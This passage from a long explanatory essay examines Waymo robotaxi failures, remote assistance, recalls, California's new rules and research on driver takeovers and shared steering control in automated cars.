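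In the August fault, the car had a real duty to wait and a real duty to clear the way, and the software wrongly put clearing the way first. In a rulebook of the kind that Censi and colleagues describe, an engineer would correct this by reversing the order, and Waymo's remedy amounts to that. Every affected car had the new software by 17 November 2025.

Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings by the time of the recall, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). More followed, including one that Talk1370 reported on 25 March 2026. In November, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix. The January case suggests one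 reason, which is that a correct ranking does not help if the car receives the answer that there is no active school bus. It is not yet known how many of the later cases this explains.

### What a remote assistant does

Waymo calls its remote assistants "fleet response". In a 2024 blog post, it said that they can see live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D reconstruction of the scene. They can answer a question, mark a lane as closed, or propose a path, but they do not steer or brake. Waymo said the car treats their input as one source of information among several and remains in control throughout.

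In Austin, the car apparently drove on because a remote assistant answered "No" to a question about a bus. The assistant never told the car to go, but engineers had built software in which that answer could let it proceed. Each person was responsible for only part of the decision, so responsibility is hard to trace and it is hard to call this meaningful human control. According to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, a US Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

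Assistants also help after something has gone wrong. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. In Phoenix that November, a Waymo car moved forward at a crash scene where police had strung tape. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that the car drove through the tape, while Waymo says the tape had fallen to the ground and the car inched forward. In both accounts, an officer had to contact Waymo before the car backed out.

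The arrangement is weak because the software must detect its own uncertainty before it sends a question. If it confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it will not ask for help. In May 2026, a Waymo taking a couple home to San Francisco entered a freeway construction zone and accelerated. One of the passengers, Elliot Slade, put its speed at 70 mph (113 km/h) and said it kept speeding up for about 20 seconds. He told CBS News (*San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*) that they heard from a Waymo representative only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over.

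### The San Francisco blackout

Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars request it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark lights with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

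Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights. The company explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everybody stops and then takes turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the software sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the early days of the service. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

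A backlog of requests for help can build quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 20 requests arrive each minute and hardly any cars wait. If an outage raises that to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait five minutes. The stopped cars block others, which may then need help too.

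The staffing is sufficient on normal days because requests arrive more or less independently. In a blackout, many requests have the same cause and arrive together. Human-driven cars do not face the same shortage, because each has a driver who can decide whether to cross. Human drivers can still jam an intersection, and Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the outage itself.

The software had the right rule but lacked the wider context. One dark signal on an ordinary evening is unusual enough to check, but after a citywide power cut drivers expect dark signals, and a driver who has passed five does not question the sixth. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively. Like a school timetable, a regional outage is relevant to the street, but the car cannot identify it by looking at the junction alone.

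There was also a failure to weigh the delay to other traffic. Waiting for confirmation looks like the safe choice for any single car, but it holds up everybody behind, and the delay grows as more cars wait. Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. Assistants who treat each car as a separate case would struggle to work out that order.

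Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after the cars handled a blackout badly, regulators should demand proof that they could cope with an earthquake. He seems right, particularly because an earthquake could also damage the mobile network the cars use to request remote guidance.

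### Police officers and closed lanes

Traffic law usually ranks a police officer's instructions above signs and signals. Software can easily follow that ranking, but it also has to identify each instruction and determine how long it applies.

In May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car recognized the signal to stop and stopped, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo found no other collision with this cause.

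A person would assume that the order still applied, because an officer who disappears behind a van has not withdrawn it. Suchan and colleagues built their system to make a similar inference about cyclists who pass behind cars. In this case, the car lacked knowledge about the instruction more than about the officer. Even if it had tracked the hidden officer perfectly, it would have needed a rule that "stop" holds until someone cancels it.

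The best-known case happened on 6 November 2026, on a freeway in the San Francisco area. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The purpose was to clear debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. A driverless Waymo tried to get past, and officers blocked it with several patrol cars. It then stayed behind with the other traffic.

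A Waymo robotaxi tried to pass police cars at a blockade, which it should not have done at any speed. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* makes the attempt sound fast, but Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a car that edged towards an opening and hesitated before an officer swerved into the gap.

Drivers at a traffic break have to infer from what the police are doing that they should stay back, since there is no sign for it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one after moving to California. He slowed down anyway, because an officer weaving in front of him with lights on probably wanted him to stay behind. This is common sense in the sense of background knowledge, which he could apply without having seen the manoeuvre before.

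Waymo had not answered reporters' questions when Police1 published its account, so it is unclear what went wrong in the software. Perhaps the software did not interpret the weaving as an instruction, or perhaps it detected a police operation but gave more weight to getting clear of slow, erratic vehicles. Waymo described both kinds of error when it recalled its cars for entering construction zones, blaming "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the zone, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On one day in May, seven of its cars had driven between the cones into lanes with active construction.

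### Recalls and California's new rules

Robotaxis seldom have to go to a garage for a recall. Waymo owns its cars and can update their software over a few days or weeks, so a recall is best understood by what the update changes.

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still signalling | Waiting for the bus now takes priority over clearing the way |
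| 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Better recognition, higher priority for the zone, lower speed when the car may be in one |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips until a fix is ready |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer who had stopped it | Software update, completed on 6 November |

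The July remedy sensibly lets a car slow down when it only suspects that it is in a construction zone, whereas before it had to be certain. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June, but Rivers (2026), citing the November filing in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed where the cars could go on 6 November, and three more entered a closed lane on 9 November.

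California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways two days later. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states, further shrinking the cars' operational design domain. This is a reliable way to deal with missing judgement if engineers can draw the boundary, as they can with freeways on a map, but they cannot exclude school buses or police officers from a city.

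California's new rules for driverless cars took effect on 1 July 2026. Because there is no driver to ticket, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Officials can also mark out an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). If its cars still enter or stay in the area, the company's permit may be restricted or suspended. The rules also set standards for remote operations staff (Sierra Daily News).

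The electronic zone is the most interesting of these because the authorities can tell the whole fleet to keep out, so the cars do not have to interpret tape, cones or a waving officer correctly. It should help at fires and large crash scenes. It suits a traffic break less well, since the closed area moves along the road and a car at 65 mph covers about 3.5 kilometres in two minutes. The officers in November improvised with their patrol cars and had no contact with Waymo.

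The 30-second rule guarantees that a call will be answered, but not that the problem will be solved. In a blackout, a company could answer every call from the fire service on time while its cars still waited in a queue for confirmation.

### Fewer crashes and poor judgement

Waymo defends itself by citing its safety record. It claims that over the miles its cars have driven with no one at the wheel, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone. Researchers calculate such figures by dividing the fleet's crashes by its mileage and comparing the result with an estimated human rate for similar roads. Estimating the human rate takes some care because people do not report every minor crash to the police and robotaxis drive mostly in cities.

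The closest thing to an outside check is a 2024 study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. They compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas, and found that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Claims are a good measure because the people who file them have no reason to make Waymo look good. But Waymo's own staff helped write the study, and it predates the opening of freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, but that analysis compares Waymo with its own past and not with human drivers.

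These results are probably too large to be an artefact of the method, and a city that replaced average drivers with Waymos would very likely have fewer injuries. However, the comparison is with average drivers, who are a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in Britain's draft principles.

The figures are also a poor measure of judgement in rare situations. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injury crashes over some distance, only one of them in a closed lane or at a police stop. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has 82% fewer of the other 99 crashes, or about 18, but ten times as many in the rare situations, or 10. Its total is 28, still 72% below the human figure. Passengers and most other road users are much safer, but road workers and police officers are in more danger.

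Most of the failures described here do not appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from its cars' eleven entries into closed lanes in the autumn of 2026, but that record is statistically compatible with a collision risk as high as about one in four per entry.

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations that resulted from the school-bus fault over about seven weeks work out to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take a century to cover that distance, so an examiner in the passenger seat would not have caught the fault, though a test built around a stopped school bus might have.

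In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child who, according to the company, ran out from behind a stopped vehicle. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who reported minor injuries. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that estimate is right, the car reacted better than a person could have.

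But it was drop-off time at an elementary school, with other children nearby and cars double-parked along the street. A car braking equally hard from about 16 mph would have stopped just short of the child (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16). NHTSA is investigating whether the car had driven cautiously enough for the place and time before the child appeared.

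## Handing control back to the driver

A robotaxi has nobody on board to drive when it encounters something it cannot handle. A private car usually has a licensed driver in the front seat, so it seems natural to rely on the driver when the system cannot judge the context. Level 3 systems issue a request for the driver to take over, while driver assistance systems leave the driver responsible throughout.

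Relying on the driver assumes that she has the judgement the system lacks, that the system can detect when it needs that judgement, and that she can apply it in time. Each assumption holds in some situations, but all three rarely hold together on a street like the one by the school.

### The judgement a driver can add

Human drivers do best in situations where the system lacks background knowledge. A driver would recognise that a bag in her lane is empty, keep waiting for an officer hidden by a van, and stay behind patrol cars during a traffic break.

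The premise that the driver will do better than the system is weaker for speed. In the evening survey outside the school, eighteen of the twenty cars were over the limit, so a takeover there would often mean going from 30 km/h to the driver's usual 40. In the minutes before the bell, a driver would do better than the system if she knew when lessons ended, but a visitor from another town would have no more information about that than the car has.

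Her skill also depends on practice, and she gets less of it if the car does most of the driving.

### Problems a system can detect

A system can usually detect that it is about to leave its operational design domain. Its map shows where the motorway ends, its sensors register a downpour, and its software can measure how clearly the cameras pick out the lane lines. Engineers can write checks for these conditions because they chose them when they defined the domain.

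A misread scene is much harder to detect, because the system may be well inside its domain and assign high confidence to a wrong interpretation. This may have happened with some of the Waymo cars that drove into construction zones.

Systems also detect danger where there is none. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, describe a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, on an English road. The Tesla came up behind a car waiting in a right-turn lane and sounded a collision warning, although someone driving manually would have seen nothing unusual. The driver took over and left Autopilot off for the rest of the drive.

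Engineers can make a system estimate its own uncertainty and ask the driver for help above some threshold, but real problems are so rare that most requests can be false alarms. Suppose a car meets a scene it would misjudge once every 1,000 km. Its uncertainty check catches 80% of these scenes and raises a false alarm every 50 km. Over 1,000 km, the driver receives 20 false alarms and on average 0.8 useful requests, so about 96% of the requests are unnecessary. She would soon stop taking them seriously. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more real problems.

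Such a check fails on the school street at 3:20, because the car correctly detects that the pavement is empty, so there is no uncertainty to flag.

### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, a kind of Level 3 system for motorways. It avoids much of this difficulty by allowing them to drive only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and, according to the United Nations, has 57 parties.

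The original version of UN Regulation No. 157 allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use to traffic jams. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and responding to emergency vehicles. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* from UNECE (the UN commission that hosts the vehicle standards forum), took effect in January 2023. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would require manufacturers that operate in several countries to provide information on how their systems identify the traffic rules.

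The sequence begins with a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If the end of automated driving is known in advance, for example at a motorway exit, the system must make the request early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. If the cause is unexpected, such as sudden heavy rain, the system makes the request as soon as it detects the problem. According to UNECE, any on-board display the driver was using for something other than driving switches off at once. Meanwhile the system keeps driving and escalates its warnings.

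The driver resumes control by taking the wheel. If she does not respond, the system starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the takeover request. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. Normally it switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop in its lane, decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or steer clear by itself, because no driver could respond in time.

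At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 to stop at 4 m/s². The system must therefore be able to drive safely for more than half a kilometre after it asks the driver to take over. This is feasible for a motorway exit that the map shows well in advance, but much less so for a problem the cameras have only just detected. A car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard to the traffic behind.

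### How long drivers need

Drivers vary widely in how quickly they respond. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) includes an experiment in which a recorded voice asked drivers in a simulator to resume control. *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, by Clark, Stanton and Revell, reports that with no time limit the drivers took between 1.97 and 25.75 seconds, with a median of 4.56. Under the UN sequence, the car would have stopped before the slowest driver took over, although a deadline would probably have made that driver respond faster.

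The next table shows how far a car travels in those times and in the ten seconds that the UN regulation allows.

| Speed | 4.56 s (median driver) | 10 s (UN allowance) | 25.75 s (slowest driver) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 76 m | 167 m | 429 m |
| 95 km/h | 120 m | 264 m | 680 m |
| 130 km/h | 165 m | 361 m | 930 m |

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these transitions. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean takeover time in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a warning timed for the average driver leaves them far too little time. Recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different situations and defined a good takeover differently.

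Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. A driver can do either before understanding the traffic around her.

Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, measured that understanding directly. Thirty-four participants watched video clips of traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they rebuilt the scene on a screen by placing the cars where they remembered them and indicating how fast each was going relative to their own. Their awareness of the number of cars improved with longer clips and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds.

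In a second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead in their lane slowing to a standstill. They chose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or leave the system in charge. In nine-second clips, they chose correctly in only 75% of the dangerous scenes. In one-second clips, the hazard ahead also kept them from looking in the rear-view mirror, which a driver needs to do before swerving.

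A wrong choice after a video would not necessarily mean a crash on the road, and a driver in a real car could start braking while still deciding. But the participants had an advantage over a real driver, because they were already watching the screen when the clip began and had no phone to put down or seat to adjust.

Longer warnings help, though the benefit seems small in easy traffic. Pampel, Large and colleagues compared 5-second and 50-second warnings in a simulator in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*. Each of the 16 participants drove four times, trying each warning length with and without a game of Tetris on a tablet. The simulated car followed a motorway traffic jam at 40 mph (64 km/h), and the jam cleared just before the handover. Participants could not take control until the warning period ended, so everyone with the same warning had the same time to prepare.

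In the first minute of manual driving, drivers averaged 63.9 mph after the long warning and 60.7 mph after the short one, though the gap had largely closed by the end of that minute. Pampel and colleagues interpret the higher speed as better adjustment to the open road. That is plausible on a motorway, but a driver who is unsure of the traffic may be sensible to hold back for a while. Speeding up sooner would hardly be a better takeover on a street with pedestrians.

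The length of the warning made no significant difference to lane keeping or to where people looked. Oddly, only the participants who had not been playing Tetris took time to settle in their lane, up to 25 seconds after the short warning. The game may have kept the players more alert. With 16 participants and no hazard to avoid, the experiment shows little more than that five seconds was enough for them to keep the car under control.

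### A week of commuting in a simulator

Most takeover experiments last an hour or two, which is too short to show what people do once the novelty wears off. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people at the University of Nottingham make the same half-hour simulated commute on five consecutive days. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes on a dual carriageway. Participants could bring whatever they liked to pass the time, and knew they might have to take over "given appropriate notice".

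More than 80% of the drivers used their phones. Others read books or worked on laptops, and a few slept. On Monday the drivers spent about a third of the automated drive looking at the road, but by Friday this had fallen below a fifth.

On ordinary days, the car told drivers 60 seconds before the handover to prepare to drive, and 10 seconds before it to resume control. Even with these warnings, the average driver on Monday drifted more than 2 metres left of the lane's centre within three seconds of taking over, crossing into the next lane, and had typically not recovered after ten seconds. By Thursday and Friday, drivers were staying in their lane, though some of this improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator.

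On Thursday, the car raised an alarm because of bad weather and gave only the ten-second warning. Drivers kept their lane better after this emergency than on any of the first three days. Large and colleagues suspect that the alarm made them concentrate. The result is encouraging, but the drivers had little traffic around them and did not have to change lanes. Their trust in the system did not fall after the emergency.

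*How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019), the full report of the study, adds that as the week went on, drivers increasingly used the 60-second notice to put their things away at leisure instead of preparing to drive. A longer warning therefore gives drivers time to rebuild their awareness, but they may not use it for that.

A takeover also continues after the driver takes the wheel. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2024 study of how drivers settle afterwards, cites work by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites two groups who found that in some cases drivers could hardly stabilise the car. Both groups recommended that the car stop by itself in those cases without issuing a takeover request.

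Sleeping drivers presumably need more time still. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a 2025 simulator study, the car reclined the driver's seat to 45 degrees and indicated whether the driver was allowed to sleep. Before a takeover, it raised the seat and gave the driver 30 seconds to take over, three times the UN allowance, before it came to a standstill. Regulation 157 rules out sleeping because it requires the driver to remain available.

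On this evidence, ten seconds is enough for most people to steer and brake on a quiet motorway. It is barely enough to learn where the other cars are, and too little to choose reliably between braking and swerving. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, and Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially.

### From takeover back to supervision

Few private owners have had a car that could issue such a request. The best-known system was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which had German approval under Regulation 157. It worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany but only 60 km/h in the United States, according to Carscoops. Mercedes was the first carmaker to offer Level 3 driving in America, where Drive Pilot went on sale in late 2023, as Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

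Mercedes paused its Level 3 system in January 2026, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, changes among suppliers and the narrow conditions in which owners could use the system. Those narrow conditions had also made it easier for the system to detect when the driver had to take over.

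WardsAuto reports that Mercedes instead chose advanced driver assistance for the American version of its revised S-Class while it develops a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Drivers who could previously look away from the road in a traffic jam must now watch it all the time, but the car can help them on many more roads.

Who has to notice a problem depends on the level of automation. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies changes of control by whether the change is necessary, who starts it and who is driving afterwards. In a Level 3 takeover, the system starts the change. With driver assistance, the driver often has to start it herself because the system has not detected the problem. She should need less time to take over, though, because she is already watching the road.

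Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants, explained why people are badly suited to supervising automated systems. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator with whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the machine fails. The operator's skills fade because she seldom uses them, yet she needs more skill than usual when she takes over, since something has gone wrong. Until then, she has to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, and people cannot stay attentive to that for long.

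Later experiments support her. Lu, Happee and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies that found that the more a system automates, the worse people perform when it fails.

Drivers can therefore become worse at supervising a system as it improves. Suppose an early version makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 km, and its wary driver misses 2% of them. An improved version makes one, but its driver trusts it more and misses 20%. Either way, 0.2 errors per 10,000 km go uncorrected. These numbers are invented, and an improved system could easily be safer overall. But a developer cannot assume that cutting errors by 90% will reduce crashes by the same proportion.

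### Monitoring on real roads

Banks and colleagues observed twelve people supervising an early version of Autopilot in a Tesla Model S. Each person drove for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, with a safety driver beside them. All had used simpler driver assistance before, and the researchers reminded them that they were responsible for the car at all times.

Eleven of the twelve drivers took their hands off the wheel for at least a minute, long enough to set off a visual warning. The car gave 20 of these warnings and added a sound in the seven cases where the driver did not respond within another 15 seconds. One driver missed the visual warning, seemed confused by the sound, and put their hands back on the wheel only after the safety driver intervened, 77 seconds after letting go.

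Banks and colleagues put the total hands-free time at 21.75 minutes out of about eight hours. That figure equals 20 periods of 60 seconds plus seven of 15 seconds, so it appears to leave out every hands-free period too short to trigger a warning, and the true total was probably higher.

The driver who let go of the wheel for 77 seconds still seemed to be watching the surroundings, but had stopped looking at the instruments. On five occasions, which were more worrying, drivers were wrong about whether they or the car was in control. One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the main road by itself, but unknowingly switched it off by moving the wheel slightly. The driver's hands then hovered over the wheel while nobody was steering. When the car did not leave the main road, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it".

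The study cannot show how common such lapses are, because it had only twelve drivers and they had to switch Autopilot on and off when the researchers asked. The software they used is old, and the version of Tesla's system that RDW approved also monitors the driver's eyes.

### What one driver tells another

Engineers have to decide what else a system should tell the driver when it asks her to take over. Clark and colleagues looked for an answer in how people hand over control to each other. They fitted a simulator with two steering wheels and had 20 pairs of strangers pass control back and forth on a simulated motorway.

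At first, the pairs could hand over control however they liked, and they said very little. In 85% of handovers, one person announced the change and the other confirmed it. Any information they passed on was mostly about speed, other vehicles and the car's position.

The pairs then tried four set methods. In two of them, the driver went through a checklist of hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action. The person taking over repeated each item in one version and answered questions about it in the other. In another method, the person taking over asked whatever they wanted to know. The last was a silent 60-second countdown modelled on a Volvo design. When the pairs could choose freely again, only 30% of their handovers were bare announcements, and they passed on an average of 1.6 kinds of information, up from 0.39.

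The drivers may have been partly copying the checklists. But they also brought up things that weren't on any checklist, such as the weather and the state of the road, and sometimes questioned what the other driver was planning. This suggests that they had come to find the information useful.

None of the set methods pleased everyone. Nine people called the checklist with repetition frustrating. Eight thought the countdown was unsafe, and seven found it stressful. Ten praised the open questions for letting them ask about what mattered to them. They covered about two kinds of information per handover with that method, mainly immediate threats, speed and what lay ahead.

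A car could do the same by giving the two or three most important facts and answering questions about the rest. It should probably say somewhat more than these drivers did, because the person taking over in the experiment had been facing the same view of the road, and someone who has spent 20 minutes reading has more to catch up on.

### Asking early and giving the reason

A system can often warn the driver before it is clear whether she will need to take over. Lu tested this with 41 drivers in a simulator. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, the car prompted drivers to watch the road. It issued a takeover request only if pedestrians crossed, five seconds before the car would have hit them. With the early prompt, drivers watched the road more, handled the takeover better, and reported less workload and more trust than with a takeover request alone.

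The car needs only a map to give the prompt, because the crossing is there even when nobody is using it. It could do the same for a school if it had the timetable. At 30 km/h, a car covers 100 metres in twelve seconds, so the prompt would come well before the parked vans.

Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve with longer warnings up to a point, then get worse because drivers lose alertness or take the request for a false alarm. They propose predicting how long the particular driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warnings left about six seconds beyond the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A driver with a laptop on her knees would get a longer warning than one who was already looking ahead. The car would have to predict each driver's response accurately, which is still a research problem.

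The content of the request matters too. In the Nottingham study, half the drivers saw only an instruction to resume control, while the others first saw advice to check for hazards. During the emergency on Thursday, 36% of those who received the advice checked each side mirror. Of those who saw only the instruction, about 4% checked the left mirror and none checked the right. The advice did not clearly improve drivers' steering, which may need other help, such as guiding forces on the wheel. With a display that showed the condition of the car's sensors throughout the drive, drivers had their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner.

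On the school street, a useful message to a supervising driver might be "School ends in ten minutes. The limit is 30, and traffic is doing 40." The reason comes first so that she knows where to look. The message includes both the limit and the speed of traffic so that she knows not to judge her speed by the cars around her, which she might not realise if she has just left a faster road. The message takes five or six seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate, while Clark and colleagues' full checklist would probably take the full ten seconds allowed.

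But a system that can tell the driver this has enough information to slow down by itself, and it should do so whether or not she responds. Her help matters more when the system detects something odd but can't interpret it, such as an unfamiliar object in the lane or a person waving. Slowing down helps then too, because it gives her more time to look. If the object is 100 metres away, she has 9 seconds at 40 km/h and 18 seconds at 20 km/h. If she never looks up, a car doing 20 km/h can brake to a stop in about 4 metres.

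## Sharing control between driver and vehicle

A takeover gives the driver the whole task at the moment when she may know least about the road. Under shared control, she never stops driving. She and the system perform the task together, and the amount of control each has can shift gradually.

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control from trading it, according to *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). A driver and car can share one control while trading another. With gentle steering guidance and adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver shares the steering but hands over control of speed. A warning does not count as shared control, because the driver still has to decide and act alone. Automatic emergency braking is a form of trading, since the system briefly takes over the brakes.

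### How a driver and a motor turn one wheel

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a motor applies a torque, or turning force, to the steering wheel, which stays mechanically connected to the front wheels. The driver feels the torque in her hands and can go along with it or push against it without switching the system off.

A simple controller works like a spring that pulls the steering wheel towards the angle the system has calculated. When the wheel is steady, the torques balance:

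T + K(θ_s − θ) = Cθ

where

- T is the driver's torque;
- θ is the actual angle of the steering wheel, and θ_s is the system's target angle;
- K is the stiffness of the guidance, or how hard the motor pulls for each degree between the two angles;
- C is how hard the front wheels pull the steering back to the centre for each degree of turn.

Suppose C is 0.1 newton metres (N m) per degree. A van door opens on the school street, and the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees to go round it while the system is still steering straight ahead. The table shows the torque she needs. The last column shows how far the wheel would turn if the system's target were 10 degrees and she let go.

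| Stiffness K (N m per degree) | Driver's torque to hold 10° against the guidance | Wheel angle with hands off, target 10° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (manual steering) | 1.0 N m | 0° |
| 0.05 | 1.5 N m | 3.3° |
| 0.3 | 4.0 N m | 7.5° |
| 2 | 21 N m | 9.5° |

The driver can easily overrule soft steering guidance, but the car steers poorly if she lets go. With very stiff guidance, the car almost steers itself, but she has to pull hard to change its path. De Winter and colleagues describe a simulator study by Mulder and others that fits this pattern. Drivers kept to their lane better with light guidance than without it, but lane keeping with the same guidance was worse when they took their hands off the wheel.

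To shift authority gradually, an engineer can multiply K by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 over several seconds. If K starts at 0.3, the driver needs 4 N m of torque to steer around the van door at the beginning, 2.5 N m halfway through and 1 N m at the end, when she is steering manually.

Speed matters more than lane position outside the school, and the driver and car can share control of speed too. Abbink's laboratory in Delft built an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot when she gets too close to the car ahead. An engineer could make a similar pedal push back above 22 km/h in the minutes before the bell. If the driver knew that the school was closed that day, she could press harder. She would be able to correct for exceptions to the car's timetable while both she and the car continued to control the speed.

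In 2003, Flemisch and colleagues compared sharing control with a car to riding a horse. A rider and a horse feel each other's intentions through the reins and the saddle, and over time each learns what the other will do. The rider can hold the reins tightly in a difficult place and loosen them on an easy path. De Winter objects that riding takes considerable skill and injures many people, and that the metaphor does not explain how to build such a car. The skill objection is more serious, because few people would take lessons before driving a new car home.

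### Sharing against trading

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink had argued about shared versus traded control in front of their students for ten years before they published the debate. Abbink defended sharing, de Winter defended trading, and Petermeijer looked for common ground, so the two main cases are deliberately one-sided.

Abbink argues that if the driver is responsible for staying ready to intervene, the car should keep her involved all the time. He attributes the familiar problems of supervision, such as lapses of attention, fading skills and misplaced trust, to trading control between driver and car, not to automation itself. When the automation guides the steering wheel while the driver holds it, she can feel what the automation is doing and correct it by reflex.

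In a simulator experiment that Flemisch and colleagues published in 2008, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. All the participants who had been using automated steering left the road, while those who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane.

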